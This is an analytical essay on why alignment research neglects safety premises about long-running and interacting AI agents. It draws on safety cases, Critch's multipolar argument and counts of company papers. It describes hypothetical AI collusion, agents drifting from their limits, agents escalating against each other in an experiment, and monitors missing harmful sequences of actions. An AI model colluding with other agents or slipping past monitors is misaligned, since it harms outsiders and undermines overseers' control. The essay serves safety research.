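# Why alignment research neglects safety premises about long-running and interacting AI systems

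## What the neglected premises are, and five proposed reasons for their neglect

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It helps companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally. That decision was simpler when models mostly answered questions. Companies now also deploy agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to complete tasks over many steps. An agent can work on its own for days, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Anyone who calls such a system safe assumes that it will still behave well late in a long task, and that copies that behave well separately will also behave well together.

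Researchers have studied both assumptions much less than questions about one model in a short test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) called the risks from interacting systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied". One group of explanations is that incentives make researchers and companies more likely to choose other questions. Another is that researchers had good reasons to leave these assumptions for later.

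### Safety cases and their premises

Writing out the argument that depends on an assumption is the easiest way to see how much the assumption matters. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope fixes which system the case covers, in what setting and for how long. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster. The arguments are claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those claims. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until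 the argument is convincing.

A premise is a claim that must be true for a safety case's conclusion to follow. Premises matter even without a formal safety case because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, companies' safety policies already contain implicit arguments of this kind.

Suppose a software company wants to run fifty instances (running copies) of a coding agent for a month, all of them on its main code base. Its argument might go like this:

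1. Each instance works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and cannot get out of it.
2. On ordinary programming tasks, the agent keeps to its limits: it leaves passwords, payment systems and access controls alone.
3. A monitor checks each action and catches nearly all breaches of those limits, so a rare lapse by one instance does little harm.
4. The agent still keeps to its limits after a month of continuous work.
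5. The fifty instances do not together cause harm that each would avoid alone, whether by coordinating against instructions or by accident.

The company concludes that the deployment is safe enough. The claim about a month of work is a long-horizon premise, meaning that it concerns behaviour over long runs or long deployment. The claim about the fifty instances is a multi-agent premise, meaning that it concerns several agents together.

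Without the long-horizon premise, the conclusion can be false even if every other premise on the list is true. Breaches may have become common by the third week, and a monitor that can handle rare breaches would then let through enough to do damage. Without the multi-agent premise, the argument doesn't rule out several instances failing at once, or actions that each stay within limits adding up to harm.

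*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers can put numbers on this. The probability that two claims both hold is P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), and the rule extends to longer chains. Suppose the company gives the first three premises a probability of 0.99 each and the last two 0.8 each, with each figure conditional on the premises before it. The whole argument then holds with probability 0.99³ × 0.8², or about 0.62. The remaining 0.38 is the chance that the argument provides no assurance, not the chance of a disaster, since a system can turn out harmless even if the argument for its safety was bad. A company that forgot the last two premises would put the probability that the argument holds at 0.97.

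Clymer and colleagues account for both premises in their template. They define a deployment window, the period for which the case must hold, and they have developers assess each subsystem acting alone before assessing what the subsystems could do by interacting. So at least some researchers have noticed that these claims need support, and the gap has another cause.

### Why a short test of one instance supports neither

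Before the rollout, the company evaluates the system in a hundred separate two-hour runs, each with one instance, and sees no breach of the limits.

We can first assume that the risk of a breach is the same in every hour of work. With no failures in 200 hours, the usual 95 per cent confidence bound still allows a rate of up to about 3/200, or 1.5 per cent an hour. A month of continuous work has 720 hours, so the clean test is compatible with about eleven breaches a month in each of the company's fifty instances.

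More two-hour runs would tighten that bound only if the risk is constant, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Even a thousand such runs sample only the first two hours. Clymer and colleagues use "drifters" for systems whose preferences shift subtly over time, in ways that a brief evaluation would hardly reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more mundane reason: the company found its models worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It also warns that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, which a monitor that checks one action at a time could miss. OpenAI concludes that an evaluation should match the length of the runs in real use. Admitting the memory problem does not flatter the company, but the post gives no figures for it, so its size is hard to judge.

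However, a developer does not have to wait for a complete month-long trial. Clymer and colleagues propose staged deployment, in which the developer lengthens runs little by little and watches whether breaches become more frequent. This could support the long-horizon premise reasonably well if failures arrive gradually and one at a time, but it offers much less protection against failures that arrive together.

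The difficulty with fifty instances is that they may fail together. If each of *n* instances has an independent probability *p* of causing serious harm, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or just under 5 per cent when *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is fifty. Clymer and colleagues introduce this formula mainly to reject it, partly because developers who catch one failed attempt will act to prevent the next. Independence is also doubtful, because the instances run the same model and read the same files. For a given *p*, positive correlation makes it less likely that at least one instance fails but more likely that many fail at once, and the company's monitor is only good for rare, isolated lapses. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson singles out the shared repository as a route to this kind of failure, because anything in the code or its documentation that sets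 off misbehaviour in one instance may do the same in all the others that read it.

Groups can also cause harm when no member has done anything wrong. Suppose one instance adds a diagnostic page that displays customer records, which is harmless because the page sits behind a login. Another instance, asked to tidy up old code, removes that login, exposing the records. Each change would pass review on its own. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) states formally that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are each provably safe may still produce unsafe behaviour as a group. The result shows that this is possible, but does not estimate how often real coding agents would combine in this way.

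Agents are already taking on more tasks in shared code bases, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). *Worse Together* (2026) notes that different users' agents naturally share computing clusters and merge queues, the lines in which changes wait to enter the common code, and warns that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents received slightly different goals for one code base, such as converting it to different programming languages, and often escalated to extreme measures against each other. Because the experimenters set up the conflict, the result shows what agents may do when their goals collide, but not how often that happens in ordinary work. The fifty-instance company is the easy case because one organisation controls every agent, an arrangement that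 Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Once agents from several organisations meet, no single company can reach the whole system.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. That is a little too strong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could sample individual systems and check whether they are only pretending to be safe. This check would be relevant to whether a whole population might defect together, but it would not address the missing login.

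### What "neglect" can mean

The claim that there is little published work is the easiest to check. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which looks for common ground between research on AI safety and on AI ethics, reports that "Individual safety does not establish collective safety" was the rarest of its themes. This finding covers work that engages with the theme across the two fields, so the theme may not be rare within AI safety.

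The claim that little work of any kind has been done is bolder, and no count of papers can establish it, because companies do safety work that they never write up. In an account of its security safeguards, OpenAI says it has long monitored internal coding agents and long-running sessions as part of developing its models. Records from such monitoring are directly relevant to the long-horizon premise, even if they never lead to a paper.

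A premise can also be neglected in the sense that it gets little work relative to its importance, which is what most complaints of neglect are about. Judging this means estimating how much depends on the premise. In the company's argument, raising either of the weak premises from 0.8 to 0.99 would improve the probability of the whole by almost a quarter, whereas certainty about the sandbox would improve it by one per cent. This measure of importance doesn't include how hard the extra evidence would be to get. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar judgement without the arithmetic. It lists multi-agent stability among its principles and advises those who deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if every agent has passed its own evaluation. Paper counts alone can't establish this kind of neglect, because hundreds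 of papers may be too few for one topic while three may be enough for another.

### Five proposed causes

**Missing benchmarks and test environments.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. Without one, researchers have to build a test before they can start a study. Reid and colleagues count multi-agent evaluation among the missing methods that other safeguards depend on. If the lack of tests holds research back, studies should multiply soon after someone releases a usable environment. An environment that goes unused for years would be evidence against this explanation. The lack of tests may also be a result of the neglect, since few people build tests for a question that few are asking.

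**Long experiments take too much time and money.** A single run can last a month, and studying a failure that occurs in one run out of fifty requires many runs. If this explains the neglect, there should be less research on longer runs, and the richest laboratories should do most of it. The hypothesis explains neglect of the long-horizon premise much better than neglect of the multi-agent one, because it is fairly inexpensive to have two instances share a code base for an hour. If inexpensive multi-agent experiments turn out to be as scarce as expensive experiments on long runs, time and money cannot be the main obstacle to both.

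**Publication incentives.** Academic careers depend on papers, and conference deadlines favour results that come quickly and are easy to compare with earlier ones. If these incentives contribute to the neglect, work on the two premises should be rare in conference proceedings but more common in technical reports from institutes and non-profits, where researchers don't need conference papers. This explanation would be weaker if such work were equally rare in both places, or if conferences accepted it at the normal rate.

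**Company priorities tied to products.** Companies may direct their safety researchers towards whatever could delay or embarrass the next release. If so, a company would start studying month-long runs at about the time it started selling or using agents capable of them, and would look first at the failures that customers notice. Research well ahead of any product would be evidence against this explanation. It would also be evidence against it if a company whose products already rely on both premises still published nothing about them, because the company would by then have a commercial reason to study them.

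**Weak regulatory demand.** Buhl and colleagues observe that where regulators set specific rules, developers lack incentives to develop safety practices beyond what the rules codify. On this reasoning, if a law requires tests only of single models, developers will test only single models. Companies do write documents with the law in mind. For example, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with requirements in California and the European Union. This explanation would be supported if evidence on the two premises appeared after a law named them and stayed absent where no law did. Substantial voluntary work before any legal duty would weaken it, as would a clear duty that produced no research.

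### The rival explanation

Researchers may instead have left these premises for later because they were premature, intractable or less important than other problems. Hammond and colleagues, who want far more work on multi-agent risks, mention that systems of interacting advanced agents were still rare and that making even one agent safe was a simpler problem that remained unsolved. If this explanation is right, there could still be little published work on the premises, or even little work of any kind, but not too little relative to their importance, or at least not at the time.

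Both accounts predict few papers, so a low count cannot decide between them. They differ on when the neglect should end. If the work was merely premature, it should pick up once agents can run for weeks and companies deploy them in groups, even if journals, employers and regulators reward the same things as before. If incentives caused the neglect, it should last until those rewards change. Both changes can happen at the same time. A company that starts research on long runs as it launches a long-running agent fits both accounts, so the timing of researchers with no product to sell is more informative. If they also waited, despite having the means to start earlier, that supports the view that the work was premature.

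A developer's conduct at deployment is stronger evidence of whether incentives explain the neglect. A company that sets fifty instances to work for a month can no longer call the premises premature, because it is relying on them. It can still call them intractable, but a developer who sincerely finds a premise too hard to support can limit the safety case to shorter runs, fewer instances or separate code bases, so that the conclusion no longer needs the premise. Failed attempts at the research, followed by a restricted deployment, would fit the intractability explanation well, while a full deployment with no attempt to gather the evidence would look much more like an incentive effect.

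The expense of a month-long experiment gives researchers an incentive to work on something else, but it can also be a good reason to do other work first. Whether it was a good reason depends on how much the experiment would have cost and how much of the safety argument rested on its result.

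## The 2020 argument that companies would leave multi-agent safety aside

An early version of the incentive explanation predates the agents that companies now deploy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) asked how technical research might reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It warned that progress on one AI system serving one person could leave the world unprepared for many systems serving many people. In November 2020, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, added an account of commercial incentives, and in March 2021 he published scenarios of how such a failure might unfold.

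### Counting people and AI systems

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They sort cases by the number of people and then by the number of systems. The software company with the coding agents can illustrate all four kinds:

| Kind of delegation | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | An engineer asks one agent to fix a bug |
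| Single/multi | The company runs fifty instances on its own code base |
| Multi/single | Several departments with different wishes share one agent |
| Multi/multi | The company's agents deal with agents that belong to its suppliers and rivals |

An institution counts as a single human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one. It is less clear whether fifty AI instances are many systems or one composite system, and Critch and Krueger accept that both views can be useful. They observe that most technical research cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk had focused on the single/single case, with one human and one AI system.

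This classification doesn't account for how long an agent runs. An agent that works alone for a month is still a single/single case, so the long-horizon premise falls in the category that companies supposedly have good reason to work on. Critch's incentive argument can therefore explain only why the multi-agent premise is neglected.

### Why companies could sell first

A company can't sell many AI systems that ignore what their users want. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), argues that this gives companies a reason to pay for much of the single/single research themselves. Products need to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the advertising industry has long needed models of what people prefer. He scored research areas for neglect, with ten as the most neglected, and called the scores "entirely subjective":

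| Research area | Kind | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching a system what people want) | Single/single | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable) | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents together by trial and error) | Several AI systems, no human | 5 | 4 | 0 |
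| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch and Krueger argue that solving the single/single problem, in which one system serves one customer, soon produces a world of many owners and many systems, whether or not anyone has studied how they will interact. They call this the multiplicity thesis. A company with a powerful system that serves one customer well has a reason to sell copies to others, and competitors who see what the system can do have a reason to build their own. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree about how to use it.

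Critch uses liability to explain why companies wouldn't study the interactions before selling. A harm is easier to define and punish legally when one party is responsible, so a company has to prevent the harms that a court could trace to its product. Suppose the purchasing agents of twenty firms all react to the same rumour and buy up a chemical that hospitals need. Each agent has served its owner, no customer has a complaint, and the hospitals would struggle to say which firm to sue. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch considered side effects of this kind, from competing systems and owners, the most likely source of existential risk.

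The scores for side-effect minimisation fit this reading. It is a single/single area, but Critch expected it to stay fairly neglected because too little legal attention goes to harms that several parties cause together. His argument depends on who bears the harm, and the number of AI systems is only a rough guide to that. The argument is therefore much weaker for the company with fifty instances, because if its agents expose its customers' records, the company faces the consequences. Critch lists no existing research area under single/multi, so he made no forecast for the case closest to today's fleets of coding agents.

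He also thought that missing research could keep regulation weak, because lawmakers rarely demand what looks technically impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but less easily if the methods are one year away or already exist. Weak regulation would then be a cause of the neglect and also partly a result of it.

Critch and Krueger expect single/single research to help later work on groups, but a breakthrough might also lead companies to release systems for many different users before anyone understands how those systems interact. Critch went further and argued that alignment research is generally unhelpful for preventing extinction, because it speeds up the release of powerful systems and shortens the time available for treaties. This holds only if alignment problems are delaying release. OpenAI used models for long tasks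 while the models still had trouble remembering instructions, which suggests that companies don't wait for a full solution. This weakens both Critch's claim about speed and the idea that the market will ensure single/single safety.

### Whether aligned systems could coordinate for us

Critch and Krueger also present an optimistic view, in which people with powerful single/single systems might agree on how to use them without any special multi-agent technology. In support, they cite the Montreal Protocol against ozone-damaging chemicals, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and the main internet protocols, which were created by a community with no formal hierarchy. In support of a pessimistic view, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which came about through the trading algorithms of competing firms.

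Critics of Critch's argument have a stronger version of the optimistic view, which is that an honest and capable AI adviser will warn its owner that competition is heading for disaster. The rivals' advisers will do the same, and the advisers can together propose an agreement and work out how to enforce it. Human researchers could then concentrate on making each system trustworthy and let the systems design the cooperation.

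The two sides disagree most clearly over the stories in Critch's 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In these stories, humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or system is the cause. In one, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they no longer need anything from people, and eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. Critics object that an automated chief executive who lets the shareholders die is badly misaligned with them, so the story describes an ordinary single/single failure.

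The defence is that alignment comes in degrees. A board of directors might at first meet regularly to correct its automated chief executive, then drop the meetings because they slow the company down and competitors have dropped theirs. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on it. The critics answer that a system that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

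I think the critics are right about the word, but their answer makes the single/single problem much harder. Solving it now requires a system to stay faithful for years with hardly any correction, which is a demanding form of the long-horizon premise. Companies can make sales without solving that problem, because customers may be happy with any system that passes the checks they know how to make. The critics' answer therefore reduces the need for multi-agent research only by increasing the need for long-horizon research.

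Alignment also doesn't guarantee skill. An AI military adviser could recommend automatic threats, wrongly believing they will deter an enemy, and its owner could trust it because it performs well at other tasks. Critics respond that any system powerful enough for such a role should also forecast the danger. That may be true of very advanced systems, but the safety case for fifty coding agents can't rely on it. In the missing login example, both agents did what they were asked, and possibly neither had seen the other's change.

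Critch calls the idea of handing these questions over to future AI "terrible". He also objects that people who have not studied how to combine the interests of many parties will be in a poor position to judge whether an AI system's answer is reasonable. On this view, AI could still help, but some people would have to do the groundwork first.

### Whether the research was premature

Some of the best support for the rival explanation comes from Critch and Krueger. They call aligning one system with one person ("single/single" alignment) the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society. If that fails, they write, more complex arrangements are very unlikely to go well. They also expect single/single research to improve the understanding of groups. A researcher in 2020 who accepted this could reasonably have started with one system, especially as so few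 people were working on the problem.

Researchers also had to decide what to study. Much of the available work put simple learning agents into games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents often failed to cooperate, but it was unclear whether this would carry over to an AI assistant that chooses its actions by predicting what a person would approve of. Such an assistant might avoid a ruinous contest because its user would dislike the outcome. Researchers might then have spent years experimenting on game-playing agents and learned little about the systems that companies eventually built.

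In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir Khan tried to make the problems more concrete for researchers who work on single agents. He revised his case in response to criticism from Robert Kirk, in what the post calls a "semi-adversarial collaboration". Khan compares a newly deployed system to a child on the first day of school who shares all its parents' values. Those values are harder to keep intact in a class of thirty than in a class of one, even if the parents check every evening.

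Part of his case is that familiar safety methods are harder to apply when agents interact. Developers looking for situations in which a system misbehaves must also search through the ways other agents might behave. An automated tester may make those agents completely hostile, which is unrealistic if the real ones cooperate some of the time. Interpretability is harder too, because researchers usually start from a known question, such as why a model classifies a picture as a hot dog. To discover that two agents have developed a private code, they must first notice that an ordinary channel carries extra information, and they may have access to only one of the agents.

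Khan also describes a failure that a single agent could not have. Suppose an agent is almost perfectly aligned, and its overseers tolerate small errors. It meets a second agent that produces more energy by damaging the environment. The first agent assumes the second is an expert and copies it. The second copies some behaviour in return, and each exchange moves both a little further from what their owners wanted, without any new training. In support, Khan notes that prompts alone can turn a helpful language model toxic.

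These are specific enough to test, so the charge of vagueness is fairly weak. The evidence for them is thinner, since it comes mostly from game-playing agents and the story of the two energy producers is a thought experiment. Khan also assumes that many systems of similar ability will keep learning in the real world over months or years, and his argument is weaker if one developer gets far ahead or if deployed systems stop learning. Kirk's objections appear to have shaped the argument without defeating it, but the post doesn't list them separately, so readers can't tell which ones Kirk still holds.

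Critch had heard the complaint that such work came too early. He writes that AI researchers used to call alignment "too soon to think about", but that in 2011 he came to believe deep learning would take off and make it necessary. One good forecast doesn't show that the next will be right, and plenty of research does come too early. He and Krueger argue more convincingly that society should examine the technical problems of many owners and many systems before it becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. This justifies some early work on methods and theory, but it doesn't show that large experiments would have been worthwhile in 2020, when researchers had no realistic groups of agents to test.

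### Whether customers would pay for it

Customers who buy several agents want them to work together. If the agents overwrite each other's files or wait for each other indefinitely, the seller has a commercial reason to fix the problem. A system that is bad at bargaining is likely to be bad at getting things done, so market competition might produce cooperative agents without a separate safety effort.

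Critch largely accepts this. He forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would have a neglect score of zero by 2030, the lowest score on his scale. He expected the field to keep growing because agents learn a lot from interacting with other agents, and he thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast machines. But he doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded", and he worried that agents which cooperate better could also collude better and exclude people.

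Commercial demand should therefore lead companies to fix the failures their customers can see. Customers may miss collusion, because it can look like excellent teamwork. If fifty coding agents learn to approve each other's work without reading it, the company using them sees fewer delays and may be pleased until something breaks. Demand for cooperation also doesn't help the hospitals in the earlier example, since they never bought an agent.

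### What short training runs imply about long-term goals

The best argument for postponing research on long horizons has a different basis. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, made it in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, in which he spoke for himself. He was responding to the worry that developers might accidentally train models to deceive them, and that such models would then seek power.

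In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the score. If the score arrives after a week, training encourages tricks that raise the score within that week, including cheating. Taking over the world would be useful mainly for goals that extend much further into the future. Shah therefore expects that training on shorter tasks will by default produce a model that grabs rewards when it can, rather than one with an ambitious long-term plan. He adds that deception learned on short tasks might still generalise to long ones, and that he knows of no argument ruling this out.

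The episode's host, Wiblin, gives the limit in his written summary as "for now, we're running it over a week at most". Shah is less definite in the transcript. He says that developers are not going to train over year-long runs, and that "maybe" they will train over "a week or a month at most". He was guessing about future training, and his upper limit was about four times the one in the summary. The remark is also older than its publication date suggests. According to a note in the transcript, the episode was recorded before Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, in February 2026.

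Shah says that the risk of dangerous long-term goals is plausible enough to justify significant effort, and he expects researchers to see many of the underlying problems in advance and make progress on them. Someone could still use his reasoning to argue for delay, though he doesn't. If a model's goals reach about as far ahead as its training runs, and those runs are short, then dangerous long-term goals are unlikely for now, and researchers could wait to study the problem until training runs get longer.

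Shah's case for delay also covers only part of the long-horizon premise. It could justify delaying research on ambitious goals, but not research on forgetting and gradual drift. An agent doesn't need a long-term goal to forget, in its third week, that it must not touch the payment system. Short training runs may make such failures more likely. If a model has trained on runs of up to a week and then works for a month, it spends about three quarters of that month beyond anything it practised. OpenAI has described models that work for days or weeks, which shows that long deployments already happen, though not how long the models' training runs were.

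### What each view predicts

If Critch is right, we should expect companies to publish a lot on making one system useful and on getting agents to work together efficiently, but little on collusion or harm to outsiders, even after groups of agents become common. We should also expect research on fleets with one owner to appear before research on agents with different owners, because a company bears the losses from failures within its own fleet. A 2024 count of safety papers from three AI companies is an early test, though a low number of multi-agent papers would fit equally well with the view that such research is premature.

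If the prematurity view is right, research on multi-agent safety should grow and also change subject once realistic agents exist. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies should all move from simple games to shared code bases and other real work. If commercial demand is enough to produce this research, the companies that sell fleets of agents should themselves publish tests for collusion, including tests that make their products look worse.

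Developers could test the claim about aligned systems by measuring how well a single instance of each of several model generations keeps to its limits, then running fifty instances of each generation on a shared code base. If newer models behave better alone but no better in groups, single-agent alignment isn't solving the group problem. If they behave better in both settings, the case for separate multi-agent research is weaker, at least for fleets with a single owner.

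For long horizons, the relevant dates are when training gets longer and when deployment gets longer. Research on ambitious long-term goals could reasonably wait for longer training runs, but work on forgetting and drift should have begun by the time companies let agents run for days. If it didn't, Shah's argument can't explain the delay.

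## What three AI companies published on safety, 2022 to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was mainly about the safety of AI systems that interact. The count covers only published papers, and outsiders can't see most of a company's safety work. Delaney, Guest and Williams worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, and wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They therefore also examined what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research, which makes the report useful for testing whether company priorities explain the neglect.

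### What the 80 papers were about

The count covers technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The study places each paper in the best-fitting of eleven categories, which draw on earlier research agendas and consultation with experts. The last column summarises the study's assessment of what each kind of research could do for a company's products.

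| Category | Papers | Likely benefit to products |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (training models on people's judgements) | 31 | Large: models become much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect: better understanding may lead to better designs |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Companies can sell systems for riskier uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for making models more capable |
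| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly negative, because limits may make agents less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | Large: systems become more reliable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Unlikely soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Valuable as companies deploy more agents |
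| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little, except that riskier models become usable |

The largest category fits the idea that companies' product needs shape their safety research. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots better at doing what users ask and less likely to offend them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep favouring methods like this over slower, less certain work in the same category, such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge.

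Commercial incentives explain the interpretability papers less well, because customers hardly notice this research and any commercial benefit is indirect. According to the study, impressive results may help a company recruit technical staff, but the number of papers may also reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of them. If one company's interests can make interpretability the second most common topic, commercial pressure leaves research leaders a good deal of freedom. The absence of multi-agent papers may therefore be partly due to what a few people found interesting.

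Product priorities don't easily explain the small amount of published research on honesty. The review judged that such research would be extremely valuable to companies, yet it found only three papers. It suggests that companies may keep this work private because it would also improve competitors' products. This is plausible, but it makes the role of product priorities hard to test by counting papers, because a topic's commercial value could explain either a high count or a low one.

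The companies published no papers in the multi-agent category, but some methods they published on in other categories depend partly on the premise that AI models won't collude. Debate works only if the two copies of a model don't cooperate to mislead the judge. A control method might use a weaker, trusted model to check code that a stronger model writes, and this fails if the weaker model helps hide problems in the code. Delaney and colleagues warn that collusion would undermine such plans.

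None of the eleven categories concerns behaviour over long runs. A paper on an agent that forgets its limits after a week would probably have gone under robustness or safety evaluations, so the count would not show it separately. The count also excluded work on reducing the risks of systems that companies had already released. The figures therefore provide evidence about the multi-agent premise but very little about the long-horizon one.

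### How a relevant paper could escape the count

A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The authors went through the websites by hand and ran an automated search of a preprint server, where researchers post papers before formal review, for titles that contained particular safety terms. They judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure.

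These rules excluded some of the most relevant work. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations that test whether agents cooperate, among other tendencies, but a title such as *Melting Pot 2.0* contains none of the search terms. Other papers on cooperation had DeepMind co-authors but no DeepMind first author. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which didn't describe its work in terms of safety. Delaney and colleagues discuss all of this and say the count of zero understates what the companies were doing.

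Melting Pot shows that at least one company studied groups of agents long before it could sell agents for office work, which counts against the idea that companies only research what their products require. But its findings, like those of other research on simple simulated agents, may have little bearing on fifty copies of a language model working in a shared code base.

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the search missed about half of his company's interpretability papers from the period. He made the estimate in a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about the count. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and were not linked on the company's website. He accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the papers afterwards because that would have treated the companies inconsistently.

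Suppose the search had a 50 per cent chance of missing each multi-agent paper. The chance of missing all of *n* papers would be 0.5ⁿ, or about 3 per cent for five papers, so the companies would probably have published fewer than five. But multi-agent papers were probably easier to miss than that, because they often didn't use the vocabulary of safety. If the chance of missing each one was 80 per cent, the search would miss all of ten papers about one time in ten. The companies therefore probably published few multi-agent papers, though not necessarily none.

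The first edition of IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* included 61 papers, but an error in the code had left out other relevant ones. The report's web page still gives the old total, although the corrected edition includes almost a third more papers. Neither edition includes any papers on multi-agent safety.

Unpublished research is a larger uncertainty, because companies may want to keep results from competitors, attackers or foreign governments, or may not want to spend time writing a paper. Stein-Perlman adds that counting papers ignores their quality and misses valuable research that never becomes a paper. Although the count is decent evidence that companies published little work labeled multi-agent safety, it is weak evidence of how much they knew.

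### Who gets the blame when systems fail together

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each category: the company's reputation, regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Reputation and regulation both provide little encouragement for multi-agent safety because, as Critch had also argued, it may be unclear whom to blame when several systems cause harm together.

Suppose two filling stations on the same road each let an AI agent set their prices, and the agents run on models from different developers. Both agents find that profits are higher when neither undercuts the other, so prices rise and stay high. Nobody told the agents to collude, and each developer can show that its own model passed its tests. Drivers would struggle to say which developer should have prevented the higher prices. The example is plausible, since Delaney and colleagues mention signs of apparent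 collusion between much simpler algorithms that set fuel prices.

Even a court that could identify everyone involved might not restore the incentive. Suppose an interaction between five developers' models would cause $10 million of damage, and the court would divide the bill equally. Any one of them could prevent the damage with a research project that costs $3 million. The project is worth doing for society, but it would save the developer that pays for it only $2 million, so each developer would rather wait for another to do it.

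Delaney and colleagues argue that unclear responsibility also makes effective rules harder to write, which weakens the second incentive. Developers might also need to test their systems together, which could raise competition law issues and require them to protect trade secrets and spend time coordinating researchers in different organisations. Cooperation is still possible. The law sometimes allows competitors to work together for the public good, for instance on technical standards, and leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for cooperation on safety.

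Customers want agents that work well together, as Critch accepted, but they may not want developers to prevent every failure. In the example, the customers are the filling station owners, who profit from the collusion. A developer that prevented it would make its product less profitable for them, and therefore less useful.

Like Critch's argument, the problem of unclear blame hardly applies when a company runs fifty copies of one model on its own code, because responsibility for an accident is clear. By the incentive analysis, AI companies should therefore have published at least something on such fleets, but they didn't. Prematurity is a likelier explanation than unclear blame, since hardly anyone was running such fleets between 2022 and 2024, when models mostly answered questions.

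The authors' forecasts also do not follow from the three incentives alone. They saw little reputational value in control, knew of no regulation that would require it, and expected it to make products more useful only by allowing companies to use riskier models. Multi-agent safety had a stronger commercial case. Yet they expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed it was promising, but listed multi-agent safety among three topics that might progress slowly without outside support. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why control was not on that list too.

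The report offers a partial answer, since it identifies nothing about control that conflicts with a company's interests. For multi-agent safety, it identifies the difficulty of assigning blame as an obstacle. For model organisms, it lists several obstacles. News that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public, the results could encourage new regulation, and a court might treat the company's knowledge of a danger as evidence of negligence. The distinction between a missing reward and a deterrent is reasonable. But because the report doesn't weight the incentives, readers cannot tell how large a deterrent has to be before it outweighs a commercial benefit.

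### Problems that appear after release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined a wider range of work, including research on systems already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and from six American universities. They credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

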